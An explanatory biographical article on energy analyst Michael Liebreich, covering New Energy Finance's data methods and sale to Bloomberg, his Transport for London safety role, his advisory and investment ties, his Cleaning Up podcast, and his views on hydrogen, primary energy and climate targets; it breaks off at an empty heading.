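# Michael Liebreich: from New Energy Finance to Liebreich Associates, and his turn to AI's electricity demand

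## New Energy Finance, its sale to Bloomberg and his exit as chief executive

Michael Liebreich (born 1963) is a British energy analyst and businessman. In 2004 he founded New Energy Finance (NEF), a London company that sold data and research on clean energy investment. Bloomberg, the financial information company, bought it in 2009 and now runs it as BloombergNEF (BNEF). Liebreich stayed on as chief executive until 2014 and has since worked as an adviser, investor, columnist and podcast host. People listen to him on AI because it needs so much electricity. AI companies train and run their models in very large data centres, and the power plants and grid connections that serve them can take years to build. Liebreich has spent two decades publicly forecasting energy, which includes estimating how much power such users will need and what can supply it.

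### Career before 2004

Liebreich took a first in engineering at Cambridge in 1984, with the university's prize for thermodynamics, and later an MBA at Harvard, according to Liebreich Associates, the company he now works through. He then worked at the consultancy McKinsey from 1990 to 1995, was deputy managing director at Associated Press Television until 1998, and moved on to venture capital, consulting and start-ups, according to the World Economic Forum's *Michael Liebreich*. He also skied for Britain at the 1992 Winter Olympics.

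In an earlier consulting job, Liebreich had learned to calculate experience curves, which track how the cost of making something falls as producers make more of it. He said in an Energy Impact interview, *Michael Liebreich* (2021), that this work led him to believe solar power would keep getting cheaper. During the dot-com boom, he built a website selling ski holidays, raised money for it from Groupe Arnault, the French investor Bernard Arnault's holding company, and then ran the group's venture capital office in London. He said in Uplight's *From Dotcom Bust to Clean Energy Visionary* (2020) that he was worth $30 million on paper at the peak and ended up with $300,000 and no job. He then travelled, encountered power cuts in Brazil and a dispute over gas exports in Bolivia, and began to read about energy.

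### The gap in the market and the business that filled it

An investor considering a wind farm or a fuel cell company in 2004 had no easy way to learn who else was investing, at what price or on what terms. The terms matter a great deal in clean energy. A wind farm burns no fuel, so most of its lifetime cost comes at the start, and the cost of borrowing largely determines the price of its electricity. Liebreich told Energy Impact that the venture capital databases of the time grouped fuel cell membranes, complete fuel cells and fuel cell cars under miscellaneous electrical equipment. Energy bankers he knew asked him how to spell Vestas, the Danish turbine maker.

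Liebreich and a friend, Bozkurt Aydinoglu, who was also out of work, began by recording hydrogen and fuel cell deals from the news. Spreadsheets soon proved inadequate because one company might have three investors, each with shares in three other companies. They needed a relational database, which stores each company, investor and deal once and links them. Liebreich found a programmer in Warsaw through a freelancing site, Rent a Coder, and paid interns £10 a day to enter the deals. The founders had thought of raising a fund and using the data to invest, but the people who saw the database wanted to buy access to it. After a conference in June 2004, they added wind, solar and biomass.

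NEF began selling in October 2004. The news headlines were free, a fortnightly newsletter cost £1,000 a year and the database cost £3,000 a year for three users. Few people used the database. NEF could see from its server logs that people who had asked for a password were not logging in, and Liebreich concluded that most were too busy to search it. He puts revenue at £2,000 or £3,000 in 2004 and about £175,000 in 2005, when NEF had 15 to 18 staff, most of them interns. Outside investors put in money on 17 January 2006, nine days before a payroll that he says he could not otherwise have met. He later told Early (2020), in *What being an entrepreneur has in common with a mountaineering drama*, that he had waited a year too long to raise money.

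The company owed its success to Insight, a research subscription priced at $50,000 to $500,000. Subscribers bidding for a project they would build in two years wanted to know what solar panels would cost by then. Others wanted to know which part of a supply chain was about to run short. Ken Bruder, who joined as head of sales in May 2006, persuaded Liebreich to sell Insight first instead of hoping that newsletter customers would work their way up to it. Clients who would never search the company's database bought the research after seeing how much data supported it. Liebreich capped consulting and events at 15% of revenue each, and took consulting work only if it used the database or added to it.

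In the same month NEF took over a team led by Guy Turner that modelled the price of European carbon permits, which companies must hold to cover their emissions. The company notice *New Energy Finance launches four new services* (Greenwood, 2006) reported 40 staff and a database of 13,000 organisations, 4,000 transactions and more than 3,000 projects. By Liebreich's figures, sales reached about £1 million that year and £3 million in 2007. He also had NEF write reports for the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and, unpaid, for the World Economic Forum. He told Uplight he did this so that a junior analyst asking the boss for a $75,000 subscription could point to the UN's name.

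### How NEF counted

NEF explained its rules in UNEP's *Global Trends in Sustainable Energy Investment 2008* (2008), by which time the database held 20,000 organisations, 10,400 projects and 9,400 transactions. It included:

- wind, biomass and geothermal projects above 1 megawatt (MW, a million watts)
- hydroelectric projects between 0.5MW and 50MW
- solar projects above 0.3MW
- all marine energy projects, and biofuel plants making at least a million litres a year
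- energy efficiency projects with financial investors behind them

Analysts estimated smaller installations, such as household solar panels, separately. They sorted investment into venture capital and private equity, share sales on public markets, and asset finance, which pays for building power plants and biofuel plants. They left mergers and acquisitions out of the total for new investment, because buying an existing company does not build anything new. When the parties did not disclose a price, analysts estimated it from comparable deals and corrected the entry if the real figure came out.

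### One deal, from announcement to total

The financing of an offshore wind farm on the Thornton Bank, off the Belgian coast, is an example of the method from 2010, a year after the sale to Bloomberg. On 25 November the project company, C-Power (2010), announced €1,289 million of financing for the 325MW wind farm. Seven commercial banks, two export credit agencies (state bodies that support their countries' exporters) and the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, provided €869 million of it in long-term loans.

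BNEF's entry for the deal is not public, but *C-Power*, in the trade publication IJGlobal, lists the kind of details such an entry needs: status and date, size, location, capacity, owners, lead banks, financial adviser and law firms. In a relational database each name is a link, so a subscriber could go from this wind farm to one of its banks and then to that bank's other loans.

The European Investment Bank's *C-Power II Offshore Wind Belgium* (2010) lists the project at 295.2MW and estimates its cost at around €900 million. The capacity differs from the announced figure because six 5MW turbines, 30MW in all, were already standing. The November package refinanced them and paid for the rest. Bloomberg New Energy Finance's *Clean Energy Investment Storms to New Record in 2010* (2011) listed a $1.7 billion package for the next 295MW, but at the exchange rate of the time that was roughly the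 whole €1,289 million, including the refinancing. NEF's 2008 rules excluded refinancing, and the company did not explain whether it had removed that part before calculating the year's total.

The deal was included in the $127.8 billion of asset finance for 2010 and made up about 0.7% of the $243 billion headline total. Its price of about €4 million per megawatt could also help to value other projects. For example, it would suggest a price of about €800 million for a 200MW offshore wind farm whose owners had not disclosed one.

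All of the money counted towards 2010, although the turbines had yet to be built. Other organisations date investment differently. The International Energy Agency (IEA) spreads the cost of a power plant over the years of construction, according to its *Tracking energy investment*. REN21, a renewable energy policy network, multiplied the megawatts completed in a year by a standard cost. In a growing industry, NEF's method gives a higher figure because it includes money for plants that will open later.

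Thornton Bank's 325MW is its capacity, the most power it can supply at any moment. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, so this is 0.325GW. Energy is power supplied over time, and large amounts are usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a billion kilowatt-hours. One gigawatt supplied for a full year, or 8,760 hours, is 8.76TWh, so Thornton Bank would produce about 2.85TWh a year if it always ran at full power.

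No wind farm runs at full output all the time. The first six turbines produced just over 155 gigawatt-hours (0.155TWh) in the 17 months after their completion in June 2009, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *EUR 1,289 M Investment Financing for the Construction and Operation*. That is about 42% of the roughly 370 gigawatt-hours they would have produced at full output. The turbines were in working order about 97% of the time, so most of the shortfall was due to the wind. At the same rate, the whole farm would produce about 1.2TWh a year. A gigawatt of wind capacity therefore does not supply a gigawatt of steady demand, such as a data centre's.

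### Revisions, and what the data changed

NEF's figures kept changing, which was their weak point. The first series in the table below comes from Liebreich's written testimony in the US Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Clean Energy Investment* (2007), where a note described the totals as "grossed-up" from disclosed deals. The second comes from a March 2008 company statement published in Al Bawaba's *Clean energy investment in 2007 was even stronger than first estimates suggested* (2008). The January 2010 figures appeared in Bloomberg Law's *Global Clean Energy Investment Dropped in 2009 Amid Financial Crisis, Report Says* (2010), and the last column is from the release that included Thornton Bank.

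| New investment in | March 2007 | March 2008 | January 2010 | January 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $27.5bn | $33.4bn | | $51.7bn |
| 2005 | $49.6bn | $58.7bn | | $76.3bn |
| 2006 | $70.9bn | $92.6bn | | $112.9bn |
| 2007 | | $148.4bn | | $150.8bn |
| 2008 | | | $155bn | $180.1bn |
| 2009 | | | $145bn | $186.5bn |

Revisions over four years raised the total for 2006 by 59%. Revisions also changed the result for 2009 from a fall of 6.5% to a rise of nearly 4%, so the figures no longer showed that the financial crisis had shrunk the industry.

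Liebreich said in 2008 that NEF set out to be conservative. Early figures ran low because some deals came to light only after the year had ended, in some cases because banks and law firms sent in their own records to earn a place in NEF's league tables. The reversal for 2009 was at least partly due to a change in method. Bloomberg New Energy Finance said it had changed its method to take better account of "balance of plant" costs in small-scale generation, meaning everything in an installation besides the panels or turbines. The totals are most reliable for comparing years within one edition.

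UNEP nevertheless built its yearly investment report on the database. In his Senate testimony, Liebreich used the data to argue that support for clean energy should stay in place for at least ten years, because the repeated expiry of a tax credit for wind power had made borrowing more expensive for developers. He has called NEF the bible of people building clean energy businesses. As its founder he is not a neutral judge, but researchers still use data from its successor, BNEF. The Climate Policy Initiative's *The Methodology behind the Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025) describes using BNEF's deal and capacity data to fill gaps in figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency. BNEF's own count of clean energy investment for 2025, which uses a broader definition than the old series, was $2.3 trillion, according to PV Tech's *Global clean energy investment hits record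 US$2.3 trillion in 2025* (2026).

### The sale to Bloomberg

Bloomberg (2009) announced the purchase on 10 December 2009, during the UN climate conference in Copenhagen. Its chairman, Peter Grauer, called it the next step in an effort to develop the carbon and clean energy markets, which were increasingly important to Bloomberg's customers. Its president, Daniel Doctoroff, expected NEF's data to add value to Bloomberg Professional, the company's main subscription service for financial firms.

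Liebreich said in the same announcement that Bloomberg would help NEF keep its lead as clean energy became part of mainstream investing. In *Hand in Hand*, an article from his years as chief executive, he said that a small company could dominate a niche, but once the field went mainstream it would have to belong to something much bigger. He also needed the money. He had taken in outside investors in 2006 and given options to staff and even to the early interns, and he was still in debt.

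The only detailed account of the sale to Bloomberg is the one Liebreich gave to Energy Impact. He had raised £4 million and told possible buyers that he wanted more than £30 million. After the 2008 crash, one of them, which he has not named, came close to agreeing and then treated him badly for a month or two, so he hired a bank and held an auction.

Nadgir's *Bloomberg buys New Energy Finance*, for Reuters, reported that the companies did not disclose the price. In 2012 Renewable Energy Magazine's *Advocates for renewables need to change their messaging, BNEF founder says* estimated "the infusion of Bloomberg money" at about £45 million, but it gave no source and did not make clear whether that was the purchase price. Bloomberg announced that New Energy Finance had "more than 130" staff, Powerhouse's *Bloomberg New Energy Finance Founder Michael Liebreich* (2020) gives 140, and Liebreich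 remembers 150 at about the start of 2009.

Some of the growth expected at the time did not happen. Turner forecast in the announcement that carbon trading would grow from about $120 billion in 2009 to some $2 trillion by 2020. Growth on that scale presumably depended on a national carbon market in the United States, and by January 2011 Liebreich was speaking of the Obama administration's failure to deliver a climate deal. NEF had also forecast in 2008 that clean energy investment would reach $450 billion a year by 2012. Investment in 2010 was a little over half that, and in the first quarter of 2012 it was 22% lower than a year earlier. Liebreich told Renewable Energy Magazine that year that he expected a couple of hard years and then healthy growth, though too slow for the climate.

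### Chief executive inside Bloomberg, and after

The staff grew to 200 by January 2011, with new offices in Tokyo, Singapore, Hong Kong and Zurich, and then levelled off; *Michael Liebreich*, a Bloomberg New Energy Finance event page from 2016, still lists close to 200. Liebreich spent a growing part of his time outside the company. In 2012 he described himself as chief executive but "in some ways" an executive chairman, sitting on industry bodies and unpaid UN groups while his team did the analysis. In his speech at BNEF's annual summit that year, he told the renewable energy industry to stop presenting itself as dependent on subsidy and to talk about health and energy security. Many of the companies he was criticising were BNEF clients. He maintained that the firm's research was a service to paying clients, that its analysts were not advocates, and that his own campaigning was separate.

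On 29 January 2014 Bloomberg New Energy Finance (2014) announced that Jon Moore, NEF's deputy chief executive at the time of the sale, and a group of senior colleagues would take over executive management. Liebreich became chairman of a new advisory board that would help set the research agenda. Its other members were Nobuo Tanaka, a former head of the IEA, and James Rogers, a former chairman of the American utility Duke Energy. The company gave no reason for the change. Liebreich continued to meet clients and chair the summit.

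He chaired the advisory board until 2017. Since the start of 2018 he has been a senior contributor, according to an IEA speaker biography, and in that role writes a regular column for the company he founded.

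## Liebreich Associates, public appointments and investments

Liebreich set up his next company, Liebreich Associates, on 15 January 2014, two weeks before Bloomberg New Energy Finance announced his successors. Companies House's *Company Overview for LIEBREICH ASSOCIATES LIMITED (08845865)* gives this date and classes the company as a management consultancy.

Liebreich Associates sells Michael Liebreich's advice, writing and speeches, and clients also hire him to chair discussions. In a testimonial on the firm's *Michael is available for speaking engagements*, the organiser of a sustainable finance forum praises him for keeping speakers to the point. Clients have to rely on his experience and reasoning, whereas NEF's subscribers could look up the deals behind its research.

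The company is also far smaller than NEF was. According to Endole's *Liebreich Associates Limited*, which draws on company filings, Liebreich is the only director, and at the end of January 2025 the company had three employees and net assets of about £497,000, roughly twice as much as a year earlier. It does not report its turnover, so the accounts do not show how much it earns from speeches and advice.

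### Public bodies

Most of the public bodies that Liebreich joined could only advise. He says he served from 2008 to 2017 on the high-level group for Sustainable Energy for All, a United Nations initiative, and a World Bank speaker page confirms that he was a member. Liebreich Associates credits the initiative with getting the UN's global goal on energy adopted. In June 2019 he joined an International Energy Agency commission on energy efficiency that recommended policies to governments.

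He became an official adviser to the UK Board of Trade, a government body that promotes trade and investment, in September 2020, according to a biography at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. He later joined the government's energy efficiency taskforce and chaired its subgroup on industry. A biography he supplied to ICEF, a Japanese climate technology conference, listed both posts as current in March 2024. Imperial College London's 2025 biography, *Michael Liebreich, Co-managing partner of EcoPragma Capital and CEO of Liebreich Associates*, lists them among his former roles, along with his UN and transport posts. He remains a visiting professor at Imperial, his main tie to a public institution.

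### The Transport for London board

In September 2012, Boris Johnson, then London's Conservative mayor, appointed Liebreich to the board of Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's Underground, buses and trams (Mayor of London, *Mayor announces new appointments to TfL Board*, 2012). This gave him more power than his other posts, because the board approves TfL's spending and holds its executives to account. He spent four years as deputy chair of the board's safety panel and two as its chair, according to *Labour election candidate challenged over tram crash cover up* (2019), from the local news site Inside Croydon.

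His exit is disputed. Liebreich Associates says he was "rotated off in 2018 after speaking out about the organisation's safety culture".

On 9 November 2016 a tram overturned on a bend near the Sandilands stop in Croydon, south London, killing seven people and injuring 62. It was travelling at 45mph where the limit was 12mph. The government's Rail Accident Investigation Branch thought the driver had most likely lost awareness and possibly fallen asleep for a moment, according to OnLondon's *Heidi Alexander says safety steps taken to ensure repeat of Croydon tram…*. Liebreich led the board's oversight of TfL's response.

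In May 2017 a passenger filmed another Croydon tram driver who appeared to be asleep. TfL ordered an audit of how the operator, a subsidiary of the transport company FirstGroup, managed fatigue. In June a senior manager, Leon Daniels, told the safety panel that an audit of FirstGroup's fatigue management had found no cause for concern. Liebreich objected in a memo that the draft minutes omitted Daniels's statement, and asked TfL either to record it or correct it. He added that he expected "all assertions made to the Panel to be supported by facts". A freedom of information request later revealed the memo, according to Inside Croydon's *High level concerns raised on TfL's answers over tram safety* (2019).

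The auditors reported on 15 September 2017 that the operator's arrangements differed from the rail regulator's guidance. Briefing notes in Transport for London's *MQ 2018/2658* (2018) show that Liebreich asked for a copy in November and that the crash investigators published their own report in December without seeing the audit. In January 2018 he asked TfL's director of health and safety whether she had sent the audit to them. She believed so but promised to check, and found that nobody had. TfL sent it on 12 February.

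The notes give two explanations, that TfL's procedures did not require staff to share the audit and that someone forgot. Successive drafts also shifted responsibility from the director of health and safety to her whole directorate.

The record therefore supports Liebreich's claim that he spoke out while on the board, but gives less support to the suggestion that this cost him his seat. When Sadiq Khan, the Labour mayor elected in 2016, cut the board from 17 members to 13, he kept Liebreich and the former Paralympian Tanni Grey-Thompson for two more years, according to MayorWatch's *Mayor Sadiq Khan unveils Transport for London's most diverse board ever*. The Greater London Authority's *Principal Mayoral appointments (non-staffing)*, dated July 2017, gives 2 September 2018 as the end of both their terms, while most of the newer members had until September 2020.

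Khan did not remove Liebreich early, and he had set the end date before the audit existed. He could presumably have offered Liebreich another term, and no public document explains why he did not. Inside Croydon wrote that Liebreich "stood down", and BuzzFeed News wrote that he left soon after TfL gave the board its explanation in July 2018. Five months after the term ended, Khan appointed the head of the Rail Safety and Standards Board to TfL's board, according to Local Transport Today's *RSSB's Phillips appointed to TfL board* (2019). This is weak evidence against the idea that Khan wanted less scrutiny of safety, although the missing audit had already embarrassed TfL by then.

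Liebreich is a Conservative who considered running for mayor in 2014, and he was now criticising a Labour mayor. But BuzzFeed News also reported that his concerns about buses and trams went back to late 2013, when Johnson was mayor. It said the GMB, a union whose members include bus drivers, backed an independent investigation into the missing audit. The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, voted for one in July 2019 by ten to none, with some abstentions.

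Khan refused. His deputy for transport, Heidi Alexander, told an Assembly hearing that September that TfL had apologised and changed its procedures. She added that the crash investigators had since read the audit and found nothing they had not already considered. At the same hearing, Liebreich called TfL's general response to the crash "very good" but warned of complacency among senior managers. The Assembly's transport committee could not agree whether to call for an investigation, according to the Assembly's *Tram and Bus Safety in London*. The committee's Conservative and Brexit Alliance members wrote a minority report in favour, citing Liebreich's evidence.

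Liebreich continued the campaign for at least three years after leaving. In 2020 he learned that TfL had begun a separate audit of the tram operator three weeks before the crash and never finished it. The draft rated the operator's risks "adequately controlled", the second-highest grade. In City A.M.'s *Tram risk audit at time of Croydon crash was never revealed to…*, he called it "beyond shocking" that nobody had informed him as chair. TfL replied that the crash investigation had superseded the audit and that the investigators knew about it. After an inquest jury found the deaths accidental in July 2021, he asked the Attorney General for a second inquest, according to Inside Croydon (2021).

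In July 2023 a court fined TfL £10 million and the operator £4 million over the crash, after both pleaded guilty to health and safety offences, according to the London Assembly's *How has the Sandilands crash impacted tram safety in London?* (2023). The convictions support Liebreich's general complaint about safety, but they do not show that anyone withheld the audit on purpose, which TfL has always denied.

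### Companies and funds

Liebreich's business posts put him close to people who spend money on energy projects. The table combines dates from the Centre for Science and Policy biography, written in about 2021, with the posts Liebreich Associates lists as current.

| Organisation | What it does | His post | Listed as current |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoPragma Capital | Advises companies and investors on cutting emissions | Co-managing partner, since March 2021 | Yes |
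| Eavor Technologies | Develops geothermal energy | Chair of advisory board, since July 2020 | Yes |
| Equinor | Norwegian oil, gas and wind company | International advisory board, by 2021 | Yes |
| Emerald Technology Ventures | Swiss venture capital firm | Advisory board, start date not published | Yes |
| Clean Growth Fund | British investment fund | Advisory board, from about 2021 | Yes |
| Sustainable Development Capital (SDCL) | Invests in energy efficiency | Senior adviser, since early 2019 | No |
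| Shell New Energies | Shell's low-carbon business | Advisory board, until April 2019 | No |

Liebreich founded EcoPragma with Henry Lawson, who, like him, had studied engineering at Cambridge and business at Harvard. The 2021 biography called it a growth equity investor, a firm that buys stakes in companies whose sales are starting to grow quickly. The current description calls it an advisory firm that also helps clients raise money and plans to have its own fund, so its income so far seems to have come from advice. EcoPragma has also taken over some of Liebreich Associates' former work, since his current biography mentions only speaking and writing under the older company.

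Liebreich chairs the advisory board of Eavor, a geothermal company whose product is unproven. Most geothermal plants depend on finding hot water or steam underground. Eavor instead circulates fluid through a sealed loop of deep wells, which would work in many more places if drilling became cheap enough.

SDCL is missing from his current list, but in December 2025 Endole still linked him to an active partnership called SDCL Edge Sponsor Participation, so he may have kept a financial interest there after his advisory work ended.

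He has also invested his own money in young companies. His investments in about 2021 included ChargePoint, which makes charging equipment for electric cars; Azuri Technologies, which supplies prepaid rooftop solar power in Africa; SFC Energy, which makes methanol fuel cells; and Zeelo, a coach travel company that he chaired.

### The Hydrogen Council

The Hydrogen Council is an association of companies that promotes hydrogen as a fuel. It invited Liebreich to join its High-Level Observer Group, and he "resigned immediately he saw its first draft report", according to Liebreich Associates. By then he was becoming known as a critic of many proposed uses of hydrogen.

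Liebreich's one-sentence account of the episode appears to be the only one published. He does not name the report or explain what he objected to. According to his Centre for Science and Policy biography, he "recently became" a member of the group. That biography does not mention a resignation, but the one he gave to ICEF in March 2024 does. He must therefore have belonged to the group long enough to include it in a biography, and left within the following three years. The two biographies are compatible, because he says he resigned as soon as he saw the draft, which may have been months after he joined. Without the draft or a reply from the council, it is impossible to judge whether his objection was fair.

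### The register of interests and the question of independence

Liebreich voluntarily keeps a register of interests, the kind of record in which members of the British parliament must declare their outside jobs, gifts and shareholdings. His company's website refers readers to it for up-to-date information on his boards, roles and angel investments (personal stakes in young companies). The register is useful because conference organisers reuse old biographies, some years out of date. The Cleaning Up website has also named Equinor, SDCL, the Clean Growth Fund and Eavor as organisations he advises. The company website's description of the register does not mention speaking fees or consulting clients, and his biographies do not state which of his posts are paid.

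In early 2019 Liebreich became a senior adviser to SDCL, which makes its money from energy efficiency. That June he joined the IEA commission that was to advise governments on how to promote it. SDCL stood to gain from stronger policies, whether or not Liebreich had that in mind. But a commission that wants to attract private money needs someone who knows why investors turn projects down, and people usually learn that by working with investors.

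NEF had some protection against such conflicts because it had many subscribers, limited its consulting and kept its analysts' work separate from Liebreich's campaigning. He lost these protections when he began to work for himself. He now advises companies, invests in them and comments on their industries, and no colleague has the job of challenging him.

Liebreich's time on TfL's board is the best evidence that a position inside an organisation is useful. The public learned of the fatigue audit from an entry in a quarterly safety report. Liebreich could demand the full document and question the director responsible, which is how TfL discovered that the investigators had never received it. He was also willing to embarrass TfL while he sat on its board. His departure from the Hydrogen Council would be further evidence of his independence if someone else confirmed it.

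Disclosure is enough protection when Liebreich makes a claim that others can check, such as a forecast with a number and a date. A reader who knows about his interest in Eavor can compare his view of geothermal costs with an estimate from someone who has no stake in the company. Disclosure helps less with what he leaves out, because a reader who knows that he advises Equinor still cannot tell whether he has held back a criticism of it.

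## His columns and the Cleaning Up podcast

Liebreich reaches the public through long essays for BNEF, a personal newsletter on Substack, and Cleaning Up, an interview podcast and YouTube channel. The BNEF column is quarterly, according to Liebreich Associates. Liebreich often makes the same argument in all three. In 2025 he wrote a two-part BNEF column, "The Pragmatic Climate Reset", promoted it on Substack and recorded both parts for the podcast.

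### The podcast and its newsletter

Liebreich started *Cleaning Up* in July 2020. Each week he or his co-host, the British climate campaigner Baroness (Bryony) Worthington, interviews someone who works on energy or climate. Guests have included the former prime minister Tony Blair, the IEA's head Fatih Birol and the oil historian Dan Yergin, whose views Liebreich has attacked in print. In Apple's listing, episodes from spring 2026 run from 28 to 76 minutes.

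Cleaning Up released episode 284 on 18 November 2026. This number excludes its "Deep Dive" series, which include nine episodes on Australia and at least five on Ukraine. The podcast reported more than a million downloads when it had published over 250 episodes, or roughly 4,000 per episode, but did not say whether this included YouTube views. It describes its listeners as senior decision-makers in finance, politics and power companies, but gives no supporting figures.

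Angus McCrone edits a roughly fortnightly newsletter for the podcast. He spent 18 years as a financial journalist, joined NEF at the start of 2007 and became BNEF's chief editor, according to the World Bank's *Angus McCrone*.

### The Leadership Circle

In 2024 the podcast named one supporter, Capricorn Investment Group. By September 2025 it had a Leadership Circle with 13 founding members, and Cleaning Up's *Can Anyone Catch China's Clean Tech Lead* (2026) lists 18. They include the power companies EDP and Octopus Energy, the grid operator National Grid, the investment firm KKR, the equipment makers Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Schneider Electric, and the Quadrature Climate Foundation.

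Companies and foundations join by invitation. Each can have its chief executive or another senior executive appear on the podcast once a year, and has a seat on an "Editorial Council" that contributes to the podcast's development. Members are also invited to private events and get publicity for their company news. Cleaning Up does not disclose what they pay or how much influence the council has over guests and subjects.

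Members that support the podcast are entitled to an appearance, so a listener cannot assume that the hosts chose a guest on merit alone. In March 2026 Liebreich interviewed a senior adviser to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and the episode notes named the company as a supporter but did not mention the entitlement. EcoPragma, the advisory firm Liebreich runs with Henry Lawson, is also a member. In episode 284 a guest interviewer visited a truck-charging site in Valencia owned by PragmaCharge and interviewed Lawson and Liebreich.

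Liebreich recommends that the world use more electricity, and many of the members would sell more if it did. Their support gives him little reason to question that view. He has still criticised hydrogen, although Mitsubishi develops turbines that burn it. In the May 2026 episode that lists the company as a supporter, he called Europe's hydrogen pipeline plans "dead policy walking".

### Hydrogen

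Liebreich tests most energy proposals by working out what they would cost, whether physics and the supply of materials allow them, and how fast anyone could build them. He has applied this test most thoroughly to hydrogen.

Hydrogen releases no carbon dioxide when it burns, so governments and companies have proposed it for cars, heating, steelmaking and much else. The world already uses nearly 100 million tonnes a year, mostly for fertiliser and oil refining, and makes 99% of it from fossil fuels. "Green" hydrogen comes from splitting water with clean electricity.

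His "hydrogen ladder" ranks proposed uses of hydrogen by how likely each is to need a significant amount of it by about 2035. Adrian Hiel of Energy Cities, a network of European local authorities, gave him the idea of copying the EU's energy efficiency labels. The table gives the rows and some examples from Liebreich (2023), *Hydrogen Ladder Version 5.0*.

| Row | Prospects for hydrogen | Examples |
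|---|---|---|
| A | No alternative | Fertiliser, oil refining |
| B | Decent market share highly likely | Jet fuel, chemical feedstocks |
| C | Some market share likely | Construction and forestry machines |
| D | Small market share plausible | Long-distance trucks, high-temperature industrial heat |
| E | Niche share possible | Regional trucks, heating for commercial buildings |
| F | Niche share possible in some places | Local ferries, light aircraft |
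| G | "The Row of Doom" | Cars, home heating |

Liebreich based the ladder's rows on his own judgement of cost, safety, convenience, air pollution and human behaviour as well as efficiency, and he gives no formula for them. The ladder does not show the size of each market. A consumer group filed it as evidence in a case before California's utilities regulator.

Liebreich's case against green hydrogen is mainly about cost. In *The Pragmatic Climate Reset*, he writes that the electrolyser stack, which splits the water, accounts for only about 10% of the cost, while electricity and heavy engineering account for 40% each. Even free stacks would therefore make green hydrogen only about 10% cheaper. He expects it always to cost at least $2 a kilogram more than hydrogen from fossil fuels. For 100 million tonnes a year, that adds $200 billion a year, or $3 trillion over the 15-year purchase contracts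 that lenders require.

When conflict in the Gulf disrupted oil and gas supplies in 2026, supporters of hydrogen argued that countries with their own hydrogen would have been safer. Liebreich replied that this would be like paying a million pounds a year to insure a house worth a million. The comparison is unfair, because a hydrogen plant also produces usable fuel in normal years. The insurance costs only the difference between hydrogen and the alternative, though by his figures that difference is still large.

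A better objection is that hydrogen's costs may fall further than Liebreich expects. In 2024, *Net Zero Will Be Harder Than You Think* criticised official forecasters for setting minimum prices for solar, wind and batteries in their models. He is close to doing the same for hydrogen. He argues that pipes, compressors and construction are mature technologies, but he also expects solar power to keep getting cheaper, which would reduce hydrogen's largest raw material cost. This matters little for cars and home heating, since cheaper electricity also helps battery cars and heat pumps, but it matters more for fertiliser, where green hydrogen competes with natural gas.

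### Primary energy

Liebreich argues that fossil fuels' share of the world's primary energy exaggerates the task of replacing them, because it counts the heat that engines and power stations waste. Opponents of climate policy often point out that this share is still about 80%, compared with 85% in 1990. Primary energy is the energy in a fuel or other source before anyone converts it. BusinessLive's *Beating fossil fuels addiction will be easier than the numbers show* (2020) explains that useful energy is the part that ends up moving a car or lighting a room.

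He compares two Volkswagens, a petrol Golf and an electric ID.3. The Golf uses about 1.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy per mile, including the energy used to extract and refine the oil. The ID.3 uses 0.3kWh, including grid and charging losses. If a household drives each car 10,000 miles a year and charges the ID.3 with wind power, the Golf uses 12,000kWh and the ID.3 uses 3,000kWh. Oil then supplies 80% of the household's primary energy for driving but only half of its miles. Replacing the Golf with a second ID.3 would take another 3,000kWh of wind power a year, not 12,000kWh.

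The saving depends on where the electricity comes from. A coal power station that turns 35% of its fuel into electricity would burn about 8,600kWh of coal to supply the ID.3, and most of the saving would disappear.

Liebreich puts the fossil share worldwide at 68% after correcting for these losses. BNEF's own estimate in 2020 was 60% of useful energy, so the size of the correction depends heavily on the method. The IEA used to make a simpler correction, counting wind and solar power as if it had come from a fuel-burning plant that was about 36% efficient. According to Physics World, it stopped because the conversion factor was arbitrary and created losses that did not exist. Liebreich also dislikes that correction and would rather measure the light, heat and transport people receive. But this requires estimating the efficiency of the world's cars, boilers and factories, which introduces more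 assumptions.

The best reply to him is that the climate responds to how much coal, oil and gas people burn, and a change in accounting does not reduce that. The large savings also apply only where electricity can do the job directly. Making jet fuel from hydrogen, for instance, wastes energy. He shows that the world needs less new clean energy than the usual statistics imply, but not that the change is happening fast enough.

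### The pragmatic climate reset

Liebreich addressed the question of speed in the first part of his 2025 essay. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan had written that the share of renewables was rising by only 0.3% to 0.6% a year. Liebreich replied with a four-line spreadsheet in which he assumed that energy demand grows 2% a year, clean energy grows 5%, and fossil fuels supply the rest. He gave clean energy's starting share as 30%, but his results fit the 32% he used elsewhere in the essay. The table starts from 32%, sets total demand in 2025 at 100, and adds a slower case that he did not include.

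| Year | Total demand | Fossil use, clean energy growing 5% a year | Fossil use, clean energy growing 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 68 | 68 |
| 2035 | 122 | 70 | 75 |
| 2045 | 149 | 64 | 78 |
| 2055 | 181 | 43 | 77 |
| 2065 | 221 | 0 | 67 |

The spreadsheet supports his point that slow progress now does not rule out a rapid decline later. But the result is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 4% instead of his 5%, the world would burn almost as much fossil fuel in 2065 as in 2025. He called 5% conservative because renewables have grown faster than that for decades, but his clean total also includes nuclear power, which has grown much more slowly.

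He judged small nuclear reactors, which Blair's institute had recommended, by how fast they could be built. Wind and solar generated 4,600TWh in 2024. A 300MW reactor produces about 2.4TWh a year if it runs 90% of the time, so matching that output would take about 1,960 reactors. Liebreich expected perhaps half a dozen by 2030 and a few hundred by 2040.

In the second part he proposed that governments give up the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and return to 2°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, had found that the carbon price needed by 2030 could reach $6,050 a tonne for 1.5°C, compared with up to $225 for 2°C. He also wanted countries to eliminate the first 90% of emissions quickly and leave the rest for later. US government researchers had estimated that cleaning up 90% of the country's electricity would cost about $125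 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and that the last few per cent could cost $1,000 or more. Under his proposal, new technologies would get money for large-scale use only if they could plausibly reach a cost of $250 a tonne within ten years.

The main objection to Liebreich's path is that carbon dioxide accumulates, so a slower start means more warming. He accepts that emissions would stay higher for longer and that the world might later have to remove some carbon dioxide from the air. Hausfather, Peters and Forster point out in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the IPCC now expects greater risks at any given level of warming than it used to. Liebreich sets out the cost of the stricter target but does not estimate the damage it would prevent, so his essay does not settle which target is better value.

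### RCP 8.5

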